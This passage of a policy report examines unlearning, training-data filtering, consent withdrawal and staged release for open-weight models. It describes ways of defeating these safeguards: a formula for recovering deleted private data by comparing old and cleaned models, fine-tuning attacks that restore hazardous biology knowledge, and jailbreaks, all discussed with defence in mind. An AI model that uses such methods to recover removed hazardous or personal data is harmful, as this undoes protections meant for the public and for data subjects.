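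Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights with a little further training. It takes far less compute, but Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Breaking the Gold Standard* that it carries no formal guarantee and often makes the model worse at other things.

Some methods leave the weights unchanged. *K-Bench* (2026) describes techniques that alter the user's input, filter the model's reasoning or edit its internal activity while it runs. A hosted service can use these techniques, but anyone running their own copy of the model can leave them out, as they can any filter outside the weights.

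What the developer wants to remove also matters. Someone who asks a company to erase their data can point to particular documents, but a developer worried about biological weapons wants to remove a subject and may not know which of the model's trillions of training tokens taught it about that subject.

### Unlearning after release

If the weights are already public, unlearning lets the developer publish a new version but doesn't change existing copies. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* suggests that replacing a harmful model with a safer one can at least make the harmful one obsolete sooner. This works only for people who are willing to switch.

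For private data, a cleaned version can even make matters worse, because anyone who kept the old version can compare the two. Wu and colleagues showed how. Both models assign a probability to every possible next token. Where the old model rates a token much higher than the new one does, the removed data is a likely reason. Their attack scores each token by

log *q* = log *p*(new) + *w* · [log *p*(old) − log *p*(new)]

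where *w* sets how strongly to exaggerate the difference. With *w* = 2, *q* is proportional to *p*(old)² / *p*(new).

For example, an attacker might type the start of a patient's record into the old and cleaned versions of a model trained on hospital notes. The old version gives "diabetes" a 25% chance of coming next and "asthma" 20%, so an attacker with only that version would guess diabetes. The cleaned version gives diabetes 30% and asthma 5%. The formula scores diabetes at 0.25² / 0.30, or about 0.2, and asthma at 0.20² / 0.05, or 0.8. The attacker now guesses asthma because its probability fell from 20% to 5%.

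In the experiments, the attacker had the first half of each removed passage and tried to recover the rest word for word. On a set of tests called MUSE, using the small model Phi-1.5, the attacker recovered 10.1% of the passages with only the old version, 0.4% with only the new version, and 22.4% with both. With Llama 2, having both versions made a smaller difference, raising the share from 38.4% to 43.8%. The new version helped the attacker even though it contained nothing from the removed passages. The unlearning was exact, meaning that the researchers had fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model without those passages.

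These conditions favour the attack. Few attackers know half of a private document, and the models were trained on the passages several times in fine-tuning, whereas a large model may be trained on most web pages only once or twice. The comparison also adds little for someone seeking hazardous knowledge, who can just ask the old model. But the result is a reason to remove personal data before the first release, when there is no earlier public version to compare with.

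### RMU and the WMDP test

Before release, the developer holds the only copy, so a change to the weights reaches everyone who later downloads them. The difficulty is that anything the developer removes has to stay removed no matter what those people do to the model.

Much of the research on unlearning and filtering uses WMDP, a multiple-choice test covering biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Li, Pan and colleagues built it with specialists for more than $200,000 (*The WMDP Benchmark*, 2024). The questions cover knowledge that is close to hazardous information or leads up to it, so that publishing the test doesn't help anyone build a weapon. Li and colleagues report 4,157 questions, while *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) lists about 3,700 in the version it uses. Guessing scores 25%. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge an attacker would need, but a model that scores high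 may still be unable to guide someone through an attack.

Li and colleagues also introduced an unlearning method, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer turns it into a new list of numbers, its activations. RMU scrambles the activations at one fairly early layer, but only when the text is hazardous:

1. Keep a frozen copy of the original model. Choose a layer (the seventh in one model) and a random direction **u**, which stays fixed.
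2. Run hazardous text through the model. Penalise it for the distance between each token's activations and *c* · **u**, where *c* is a number that sets how large the activations should become.
3. Run harmless Wikipedia text through both models. Penalise the new model for any difference from the frozen copy.
4. Adjust the weights in the chosen layer and the two before it to reduce the total penalty.
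5. Repeat for a few hundred batches of text.

If *M*(*t*) stands for the new model's activations on a token *t*, and *M*₀(*t*) for the frozen copy's, the total penalty is

average of ‖*M*(*t*) − *c* · **u**‖² over hazardous text + α · average of ‖*M*(*t*) − *M*₀(*t*)‖² over harmless text

A large α protects the model's other abilities but weakens the removal of hazardous knowledge. The later layers can make little use of the oversized, meaningless activations, so the model fails on hazardous questions and works normally on the rest.

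| Model | Biology questions, before and after RMU | Cybersecurity questions, before and after | General knowledge, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr (7 billion weights) | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi (34 billion) | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral (8×7 billion) | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

The method also resisted an automated jailbreak. The attack got the original Yi model to answer two hazardous questions in fewer than 50 steps, but the model treated with RMU still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps.

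RMU was less precise than the general knowledge scores suggest. The model's scores also fell sharply in introductory virology and computer security, which nobody had meant to remove. Li and colleagues found the same problem when they used RMU to remove ordinary school and university subjects. Removing economics lowered the model's econometrics score by only about four points, but removing law lowered its jurisprudence score from 71% to 37%.

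"The WMDP Benchmark" (2024) introduced an unlearning method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). It was designed for hosted models, whose developer can apply it just before putting the model into service. Fine-tuning an unlearned model on text about cybersecurity restored its score on the benchmark's cybersecurity questions, and the paper concluded that RMU doesn't reduce the risk from models with public weights.

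### Hidden knowledge and relearning

If a model's test score recovers after fine-tuning, the knowledge may still have been there, or the fine-tuning may have taught it again. The difference matters to a developer because an attacker needs good teaching material to restore knowledge that is gone, whereas almost any related text might bring back knowledge that is only hidden.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether unlearning removes information or only hides it. They chose facts that don't help a model guess one another, such as the years of various events. They applied unlearning to all of them, then fine-tuned the model on four-fifths (628 facts) and tested it on the remaining 157. Learning when a treaty was signed doesn't tell a model when the World Health Organization was founded, so if the model gets that date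 right again after fine-tuning, the date must still have been in the weights after unlearning.

The model got most of them right. Deeb and Roger divided its score on the 157 facts by the score of a model that had the same fine-tuning but no unlearning. For facts learned in the original training, the ratio was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods they tried, including RMU. As a check, they fine-tuned a model on some invented birthdays and tested it on others, which it had never seen. It scored 31% at best, not far above guessing, so the fine-tuning itself wasn't supplying the answers.

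They also taught a model the invented birthdays by fine-tuning and then applied unlearning. This time two of the three methods did much better, with less than 35% recovery. Facts added late seem easier to remove than facts from the main training. Tests based on invented facts therefore overstate how well unlearning works, since a developer mostly wants to remove what a model learned from the web.

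Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, measured how little effort it takes to recover unlearned knowledge. They used eight unlearning methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from a version of Llama 3 with eight billion weights, producing 65 models at various stages of unlearning. They then tried eleven attacks on each model. The table lists the best model from four of the methods.

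| Model | Hazardous biology score | Score after the most effective tampering | Conversation score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 | 70% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 57% | 6.8 |
| ELM | 24% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 66% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 36% | 1.2 |

The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 points. TAR, the tamper-resistant training method that also did badly at preserving refusals, kept the score low, but the model it produced could barely hold a conversation.

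Sixteen steps are far too few to teach a model a field of biology, so these results agree with Deeb and Roger's finding that approximate unlearning mostly hides knowledge. *K-Bench* observes that such unlearning methods still treat a model's answers to test questions as sufficient evidence of the knowledge it contains, but this measure misses hidden knowledge.

### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh one

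If the old weights still hold the knowledge, a developer could start with new ones. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether old weights retain knowledge, using small models with 100 million weights. They trained one model on English and Korean text and another on English only, then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until their outputs were practically the same. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model still learned it much faster.

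By contrast, a network that started from random weights and learned to imitate the same English-only model was about as slow to learn Korean as that model itself. Two models can therefore give nearly identical answers even though one could regain an ability much faster.

In practice, a developer has no English-only model to copy, because it would release that model if it had one. So Lee and colleagues applied ordinary unlearning to the bilingual model and trained a fresh network to imitate the result. The copy resisted relearning far better than the unlearned model did, and in some cases almost as well as a model never trained on Korean. The unlearned model's hidden knowledge didn't show in its outputs, so the copy couldn't learn it. But the copy inherits the unlearned model's faults. In a similar test with arithmetic, RMU had damaged the abilities it was supposed to keep, and copying gave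 weaker results.

Training a fresh network is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model instead of replacing it. The starting weights become

(1 − α) · *w* + α · β · *N*

where *w* is the unlearned model's weights, *N* is random noise and β sets the size of the noise. At α = 0 nothing changes. At α = 1 only noise is left. The network then learns to imitate the undamaged unlearned model. At its strongest setting, this matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computing. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas a filter has to check all of it.

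This is the most promising unlearning result so far, and Lee and colleagues report that it also improves resistance on WMDP. But most of the detailed evidence comes from tiny models with artificially neat divisions between what to keep and what to remove. For a leading model, 60% of the cost of training is still a great deal of money. The method is more affordable for small models, because developers often make them by distilling a larger model anyway and could do the unlearning before that step.

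### Deep Ignorance and data filtering

The fullest public test of filtering is by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and 550 billion tokens of text, and tried to keep out knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Their filter has two stages:

- A program searches every document for words from a list, such as "pathogen". Documents with fewer than two of them go straight into the training data. In the main dataset that was about 92% of documents.
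- A small AI model, trained on nearly 200,000 examples, reads the rest and estimates whether each one is really about the unwanted subject.

Running the small model took 0.83% of the computing needed for training, because the word search had already cleared most documents. For the two main filtered models, the researchers dropped every flagged document, 8.4% of the total, from the main training data as a precaution. They used the small model to keep harmless flagged documents only in the last phase of one model's training.

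WMDP needed some changes before it could measure the effect of filtering. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on its biology questions, so a model can do quite well without any knowledge of biology. O'Brien and colleagues kept only the 868 questions that other models couldn't guess from the answer options alone. They also made a version of the test that never presents the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering caused no measurable loss in unrelated subjects.

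The researchers then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on 24,453 papers about the filtered subjects. They made two passes through the papers, for a total of about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The models showed substantial resistance throughout and, according to the researchers, withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text didn't restore any of the filtered knowledge, but it quickly wore away circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's handling of harmful text much as RMU does.

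The likely reason is that a filtered model has no hidden knowledge to uncover, so the attacker has to teach it the subject. Changing the weights can achieve about this much at most, since even a model without any knowledge of the subject can be trained on it. How much protection this gives depends on how hard the teaching is. The attack ran for 17 hours on two high-end chips, which anyone could rent for perhaps a hundred dollars. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps isn't much, and put more hope in the scarcity of good teaching material. Their attack used a ready-made collection of fairly harmless papers, and someone who wanted to teach a model the dangerous parts would need expert help to assemble the texts. Nobody has measured how big an obstacle this is. As with refusals, the public also loses this protection once one person has done the work and shared the result.

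### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A model trained on filtered data lacks the dangerous facts, but it can still use them if the prompt supplies them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats based on summaries of scientific papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary.

This matters more now that models search the web themselves. A person who can find the right paper could read it without a model, which partly answers the worry. But finding and understanding the paper are part of the work, and a model might do both for a beginner. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search better in their own field than outsiders do. A model that lacks knowledge of a field may have the same handicap, but they know of no test of this in large models.

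Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it fail these questions even when the prompt contained the answer. But combining such prompts with fine-tuning defeated every defence the researchers tried. They also tried teaching the model false biology instead of true biology. This worked no better than filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores.

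A filtered model's ability to use knowledge supplied to it can be an advantage when the model is hosted. The developer could connect the model to a library of sensitive papers for approved virologists and withhold the library from everyone else. With an open-weight model, anyone with a copy can connect it to whatever library they like.

### The result for gpt-oss, and what a filter can remove

Other evidence on filtering is mixed. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in *Deep Ignorance*, says Anthropic also reduced harmful abilities by filtering while keeping useful ones. But Casper and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which Eric Wallace and others at OpenAI found a version of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss.

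Developers rarely publish how much they filtered or how, so it is hard to say why the results differ. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the filter matter a lot. Model size could matter too. The larger gpt-oss model has roughly 120 billion weights, compared with 6.9 billion in *Deep Ignorance*, and a more capable model may learn more from the few documents a filter misses, or work out the missing facts from harmless ones. If so, filtering would fail on the models that most need it. Nobody has yet publicly run the *Deep Ignorance* experiment at that scale, so this remains a guess, but it is the main reason not to rely on filtering alone. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (July 2026), by Inkling's developer Thinking Machines Lab, also calls the removal of dangerous knowledge an active research question rather than an established solution.

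A mistake in filtering is also expensive to fix, because the developer may discover it only after training and would then have to train the model again.

Filtering seems to work best on precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents. For example, a model can't infer the details of an unusual laboratory technique, and a limited number of papers describe them. Rudeness and willingness to help with a crime don't depend on such details, and a model can learn them from almost any part of its training data. Models trained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to push into harmful answers than unfiltered ones, perhaps because a model must be able to recognise bad behaviour to avoid it. Casper and colleagues add that removing a whole scientific field has worked better than removing a narrow topic within one.

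Unlearning suits biology fairly well. Li and colleagues thought a model could lose its knowledge of historical weapons programmes without becoming much less useful to medicine. They were less sure about chemistry and didn't try to unlearn it, because the damage to the model's general abilities might have outweighed the benefit.

Cybersecurity is the hardest case. The WMDP questions on it test whether a model can follow source code, interpret network traffic, and use well-known security tools. Programmers use much the same skills to find bugs, and the hazardous text that Li and colleagues used for this part came from GitHub, where programmers share their work. A filter strict enough to remove these skills would probably ruin the model for programming. It would also deny the model's help to people who defend networks, who need to recognise an attack to stop it.

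Even a model with no knowledge of past attacks could work out new ones if it was good enough at reading code. When GLM 5.3 turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, the key information was in the fixes. Filtering the training data could not have kept that information from the model, because the attacker supplies it in the prompt.

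## Withdrawing consent after training

A developer that filters its training data decides what to leave out, but the people who wrote the data or appear in it may want a say too. Many of them make up their minds only after the model exists. A voice actor, for example, may regret licensing some recordings. Other people were never asked for consent, and they object when they find out that a developer used their photographs or code.

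A request to stop using someone's work could apply to future training sets, future versions of the model, copies the developer hosts, and copies other people hold. Suppose a programmer put a library for reading weather data on GitHub. A developer collected it along with millions of other projects, trained a coding model on them, and published the weights. The programmer now asks the developer to remove her code.

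- **Future training sets.** The developer can delete the library from its dataset in minutes. If it has also published the dataset, other people have the old version and can train on it. Some programmers will have copied the library into their own projects, where a search for her account won't find it.
- **Future versions of the model.** A model trained from scratch on the new dataset learns nothing from her files. But many new versions are the old weights with some further training, and those keep whatever the old weights learned.
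- **Copies the developer hosts.** The developer can take the model down, retrain it or attempt unlearning. If it runs the model as a service, it can also add a filter that blocks any output matching her code, which is much cheaper but leaves the weights as they were.
- **Copies other people hold.** The developer can announce that it has a cleaner version. Whether anyone switches is up to them.

How much the old weights matter depends on how much the model relies on one person's data. A model trained on hundreds of millions of files would behave almost identically without one weather library, so the library's programmer loses some control over her work but probably suffers little practical harm. But a model fine-tuned on one actor's voice gets nearly all its value from that actor, and anyone with a copy can make the voice say things the actor never said.

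### BigCode's opt-out

The best-documented attempt to let people withdraw comes from BigCode, an open research project that Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow run to build coding models. BigCode published its training data as a dataset called The Stack. The first version contained only code under permissive licences, which allow anyone to reuse it with few conditions. BigCode still let programmers look themselves up in a tool called "Am I in The Stack" and ask for their code to be removed.

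Few people asked BigCode to remove their code from its training dataset. It received nine requests before the first cut-off date, 31 October 2022, according to *SantaCoder* (2023). The nine people had 299 repositories (project folders), and BigCode removed the 138 that were in the dataset. By the time it trained its larger model, StarCoder, 44 people had opted out, according to *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023). For StarCoder2, whose deadline was 20 November 2023, BigCode removed 1,561 repositories belonging to 91 users and organisations, as reported in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024). These contained 22,066 files, or roughly one in 30,000 of those BigCode had collected.

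These numbers are weak evidence that everyone else agreed. To opt out, a programmer had to know that The Stack existed, check the tool and act before the deadline. BigCode announced the StarCoder2 training run on X, and most of the people whose code it had collected probably never saw the announcement.

Some contributors who knew about the opt-out process couldn't use it. In a forum thread titled *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, a contributor to the NixOS software project objected to the use of their work but had no authority to opt out for the organisation that owned the repositories. When only the account owner can opt out, the many other contributors to a large project have no say.

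For those who did opt out in time, the process worked on the next training set and on any model BigCode trained from it. It worked less well on everything else:

- *The BigCode Project Governance Card* counted 50,200 downloads of the dataset. The terms oblige users to move to the newest version, but BigCode can't see whether they do.
- The opt-out covered individual repositories. *StarCoder* (2023) acknowledges that permissive licences let people duplicate code elsewhere, which makes the copies hard to remove.
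- *The BigCode Project Governance Card* describes removing someone's data from weights that already exist as an open technical challenge.

Programmers had until 20 November 2023 to opt their code out of StarCoder2's training data. BigCode published the model's weights in early 2024, and no later request can change how training shaped them. A Hugging Face user called arborelia complained of roughly this problem in *Legal issue(s)*. BigCode's tool showed that arborelia's code was gone from version 2.1 of The Stack, but Hugging Face was still distributing version 2.0.1, which BigCode had used for StarCoder2.

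Arborelia also objected that the code had never had a licence. The second version of The Stack did include unlicensed files, but it left out "copyleft" code, whose licences require people to share their changes on the same terms. Lozhkov and colleagues explain that they excluded copyleft code because they weren't sure how that community felt about AI training and because there was relatively little of it. Oddly, this meant that BigCode excluded code whose authors had given conditional permission while using code whose authors had given no permission at all.

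BigCode still offered more than most developers do. Its *How we manage IP* points programmers to a list of models trained on The Stack, so they can see which models may have been trained on their code. Lozhkov and colleagues note that the developers of Code Llama, Mistral and DeepSeekCoder published weights without disclosing their training data. Programmers can't search those datasets, so they can't tell whether they have any code to withdraw.

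### What European data-protection law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. The programmer's name and email address in the files would fit that definition more clearly than the code itself. Three of the GDPR's provisions matter most here.

Article 7(3) lets people withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. Before they consent, the organisation must tell them about this right. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier processing unlawful, including training a model on their data with valid consent.

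Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased in certain cases, including when an organisation has processed it unlawfully, or when they withdraw consent and the organisation has no other legal ground for keeping it. Exceptions include freedom of expression and some research. If the organisation has made the data public, it must take "reasonable steps", given the available technology and the cost, to tell others who are processing the data about the request.

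Article 19 requires the organisation to tell each recipient of the data about an erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The organisation must also name the recipients if the person asks.

Articles 17 and 19 of the GDPR oblige a developer to pass on an erasure request, but not to get copies back. A developer that let anyone download its weights has no list of recipients, so it can argue that notifying each of them is impossible. One that approved every download has a list and would have to notify everyone on it. Developers that were more careful about who got the files therefore have a greater obligation.

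A company in Europe that runs a downloaded model may have its own duties under the GDPR if the weights contain personal data. The programmer could send it a separate request, but she would have to find the company first. The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal or household activity, so a hobbyist with a copy at home usually wouldn't have to comply.

People who were never asked for consent can't withdraw it under Article 7(3). Developers that train on web data usually rely on a different legal ground, "legitimate interest", which requires them to weigh their purpose against the effect on the people concerned. Those people can object under Article 21 and, if the objection succeeds, ask for erasure under Article 17. They then face the same difficulty as someone who withdraws consent.

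### Whether weights contain personal data

All of these duties depend on whether the weights contain personal data. If they contain the programmer's email address, storing them is processing her data, and the developer needs a legal ground for as long as it stores them. If they don't, the developer last used her data in training, and the model contains none of it to erase.

The data-protection authority of Hamburg took the second view in July 2024. According to its *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a language model stores no personal data, because its weights record statistical relationships between tokens and hold no entries about particular people. Merely storing the model therefore isn't processing. People could still demand correction or deletion of a system's inputs and outputs, as Digital Policy Alert's *Published HmbBfDI position on nexus between the General Data Protection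 Regulation* explains. That right is useful for a hosted model, whose operator can filter a name out of the replies, but it does little about a copy on someone's own computer.

Five months later, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together the national authorities, rejected any general rule of that kind. In its Opinion 28/2024, it said that models trained on personal data can't always be considered anonymous and that authorities should judge each one separately. Global Relay's *EDPB opinion on AI models and use of personal data* sets out the two conditions for calling a model anonymous. It must be very unlikely that anyone could identify the people whose data went into the model, or that anyone could extract their data by querying it. These conditions will be harder to meet for open weights than for a hosted model, because anyone can attack open weights with any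 method for as long as they like.

The Board's approach fits the technical evidence better. Wu and colleagues' attack on Llama 2 showed that weights can hold passages word for word, at least when the training data repeats them. Germany's federal data-protection commissioner, BfDI (2025), also says that language models can reproduce personal information verbatim. Hamburg's account may well be right about most people who appear once or twice in trillions of tokens, but it is hard to reconcile with a model that can output a famous politician's date of birth. The same weights can hold some people's data and not others', which is a reason to decide case by case, although finding the answer then takes a lot of work.

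The opinion also covers models built on data that the developer had no right to use. Authorities can impose fines or temporary limits, or order the data erased, according to A&O Shearman. The EDPB adds that if erasing part of the data isn't possible, an authority may, where proportionate, order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model itself. It also expects a company that deploys someone else's model to check appropriately whether the developer built it lawfully. That gives authorities a way to reach businesses that run open weights, though they would have to deal with each business separately.

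### Whether weights contain copies of works

The programmer could also turn to copyright, which protects the code itself. In November 2025, courts in Britain and Germany, ruling a week apart, disagreed on whether a model's weights can be a copy of the works used to train it.

In the British case, Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, as Tobitt (2025) reports. Its remaining claim was that Stability AI had brought an "infringing copy" into the country. Getty argued that the weights counted as such a copy because making them in the UK would have infringed its rights, as Adde (2026) describes in *Getty Images v Stability AI*.

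On 4 November, the High Court disagreed. It accepted that an electronic file could be an infringing copy, but only if it contained or reproduced the work. Stable Diffusion's weights did neither, according to Mondaq's account of the judgment. Using copies of the photographs in training was not enough to make the weights an infringing copy.

GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI in Munich over song lyrics. On 11 November, the regional court ruled that a model that has memorised lyrics contains a reproduction of them. The court applied the EU exception that allows copying for text and data mining to the preparation of the training data, but not to memorisation in the model, as Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) quotes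 the central finding, that the lyrics "are reproducibly fixed in the models". No trick prompt was needed to retrieve them, and the court thought the details of how memorisation works didn't matter.

The courts disagreed partly because the facts differed. The Munich court saw a model reproduce the lyrics, while the London judge found that Stable Diffusion didn't store Getty's photographs, so both courts could be right about the models they considered.

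Both rulings have been appealed. In December 2025, the High Court let Getty appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", and the case went to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. The appeal can't settle whether the training was lawful, because Getty had withdrawn that claim. Preiss and Hersey (2025), in *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization'*, expected OpenAI's appeal to depend on whether memorisation counts as reproduction. That appeal was still open in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

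On 31 July 2026, the Munich court went further in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno over six songs. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also stores a work imperfectly and still counts as a copy. The court found that Suno had infringed copyright by training on the songs, memorising them in the model and offering the model to the public, and through the songs the model produced.

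The court ordered Suno to stop storing the six songs as parameters and to stop offering that model in Germany, with a penalty of up to €250,000 per breach, according to PPC Land. JUVE Patent noted that the judgment wasn't yet enforceable. If it becomes enforceable, Suno can comply because it hosts the model, and so can retrain it without the songs or block German users.

If a developer had published such a model's weights, then under the Munich reasoning everyone in Germany who stored a copy would also be storing the songs, though exceptions for private copying might apply. Rights holders could then sue download sites, hosting companies and businesses directly. Of all the legal routes, this comes closest to reaching copies that other people hold, but rights holders would have to find and sue each defendant separately.

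It would be of limited use to the programmer. She would have to show that the model can reproduce her library, which is unlikely for code that appeared only once or twice in training. She may also have licensed the copying. The MIT licence, for example, lets anyone copy code if they keep the copyright notice, so she might have to argue that the weights did not include the notice.

In the United States she would have less law to rely on. Taylor Wessing notes that in *Kadrey v Meta*, a 2025 ruling about books used to train Llama, the court didn't examine whether weights are copies. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's top court has suggested Google could be liable for Gemini responses that infringe copyright. That opinion concerns a model's output, which Google can filter because it hosts the model.

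### Orders to delete a model

American regulators have made companies delete models. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled with Everalbum, which had used pictures from customers of its photo app, Ever, to develop facial recognition. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about the feature and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. Everalbum had to delete those photos and any facial recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' pictures.

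Deleting the whole model avoided the difficulty that BigCode couldn't solve, because nobody had to work out which weights came from which photo. It also took away what the company had gained by misusing the photos, which deleting the photos alone would not have done.

An order to delete a model can work when one company holds the only copy or knows who holds the others. In 2023, the FTC told the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete images from its facial recognition system and the algorithms developed from them, and to direct third parties to do the same. Rite Aid had few suppliers, and they were under contract. If Everalbum had published its weights, the FTC's order against it would have bound only Everalbum. Anyone who had downloaded the weights could have kept using their copies, because a regulator can give orders only to parties it can identify.

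Even for a hosted model, deletion suits some cases much better than others. It is reasonable when a company built the model mainly on data it obtained by deception. But if one person out of millions withdraws consent for their data in a leading language model, deleting the model would take it away from everyone else who uses it, and a regulator would probably find that disproportionate. The regulator also has to trust that the company kept no copy and hasn't trained a second model on the first one's answers.

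### Asking for consent to something irreversible

Because withdrawing consent can't recall published weights, some of the protection has to come before anyone consents. People agree more readily to something they think they can stop. An actor who would let a company use recordings in a hosted voice service under a two-year contract might refuse to have the same voice in a file that strangers can keep and alter. Consent to the hosted service therefore doesn't cover release of the weights, and a developer that wants to publish them has to ask separately and say that publication can't be undone.

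Under the GDPR, a developer must tell people before they consent that they can later withdraw. Saying only "you can withdraw at any time" is legally accurate but misleading, because withdrawal won't affect copies of the model that have already been downloaded. An honest request to a voice actor would give the planned release date and explain that withdrawing before then removes the recordings completely, while withdrawing afterwards affects only later models. It would also warn that others could make the voice say anything, and offer use in a hosted service as a separate choice.

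One objection is that people often lawfully publish things they can't take back. A novelist can't recall books from readers' shelves, and someone who gives a newspaper interview can't remove it from the archives. The programmer released her library under a licence that lets anybody copy it, and a commenter in the NixOS thread asked why anyone would contribute to an MIT-licensed project and then object to reuse. The Apache 2.0 licence describes its copyright permission as irrevocable.

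This shows that irrevocable use is not wrong in itself, but not that developers can skip asking, because the novelist and the interviewee know what publication means when they agree to it. A programmer who chose a licence in 2012 knew that other people would copy her code, but she could hardly have foreseen a model that learned from it to write code of its own. Courts may well hold her to the licence anyway, since its wording is broad and licences would be worthless if authors could reinterpret them whenever technology changed. But she could give permission only for herself, not for a person whose email address she pasted into a comment or for an author who never attached a licence.

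The comparison with books is weakest for voices and faces. A published interview is a fixed record of what the person said, but a voice model can produce an unlimited number of new statements, so the person is agreeing to uses that nobody can list in advance. Separate, explicit consent seems clearly worth the trouble for voices and faces, especially since such a model may need recordings from only a handful of people.

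Asking everyone for consent isn't practical for a model trained on most of the public web. A strict consent rule could also penalise the more open developers unless it came with a duty to disclose training data. BigCode drew complaints partly because it published its dataset and gave people a tool to search it. A developer that hides its dataset gets fewer complaints, because nobody can prove their data was used.

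A more modest rule would require developers to publish a searchable list of sources before training, give people enough time to object, and advertise the deadline well beyond their own followers. BigCode published such a list before training StarCoder2. Objecting at that stage can keep someone's work out of the weights altogether, which no request can do after release.

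## Staged release

In a staged release, a developer widens access to a model step by step and decides at each step whether to go on. The aim is to find faults while the developer can still do something about them. Access can widen in three ways:

- **Who gets it.** The developer might begin with a few testers, then admit vetted customers, then everyone.
- **What they can do.** People might first use the model through a chat window, then through an API, then fine-tune it on the developer's servers, and finally download the weights.
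- **Which model they get.** The developer might publish a small version and hold back the most capable one.

A developer can combine these. In 2019, OpenAI gave four research institutions access to versions of its GPT-2 model that the public couldn't yet download.

| Kind of access | What the developer can learn | How the developer can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat or API | Ordinary faults, jailbreaks and attempted misuse | Switch it off |
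| Hosted fine-tuning | What people train the model to do, and how well its safeguards survive | Switch it off and delete the altered versions |
| Weights for named partners | Whatever the partners find and report | Ask for the files back and rely on a contract |
| Weights for everyone | Complaints, published research and public derivatives | It can't |

Evidence that might stop a developer from publishing the weights has to come from the first three rows. Zhang says access becomes irreversible when the weights become public. The developer's control starts to weaken a little earlier, when the first partner receives a copy.

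Casper and colleagues describe split deployment as another possible step before publication. The developer releases some of the model's layers and keeps the rest on its servers, so nobody else can run the whole model independently. Attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers, though, and researchers don't yet know how many layers of a large model a developer would have to withhold to prevent this. Split deployment is also slow, because the two parts must exchange data for every token.

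### GPT-2 in 2019

GPT-2 was a language model that could continue a prompt with several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI released it in four sizes over nine months. The smallest, with 124 million weights, came out in February 2019, followed by 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email or flood social media with abuse.

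Each of these steps was irreversible, unlike a move from chat to API. If the 355-million-parameter version caused trouble, OpenAI could not recall it and could only withhold the next one.

Between releases, OpenAI staff read forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. They found people discussing misuse, but these people seemed to know little about machine learning, and there was no sign that anyone was writing the code for it. The discussions had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues admit that this method couldn't rule out misuse by states or sophisticated criminals, who don't plan operations on public forums.

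The four partners looked at questions that forum posts couldn't answer:

- At Cornell University, researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest 6.91.
- At the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.
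- The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still detect GPT-2's text after fine-tuning, and the University of Oregon studied the model's biases.

OpenAI also built its own detector, which caught about 95% of the largest model's text. If a website checked a million posts, 10,000 of them written by GPT-2, a detector that was right 95% of the time about both kinds would correctly flag 9,500 posts but wrongly flag 49,500 written by people. OpenAI had estimated in August that a usable detector would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time.

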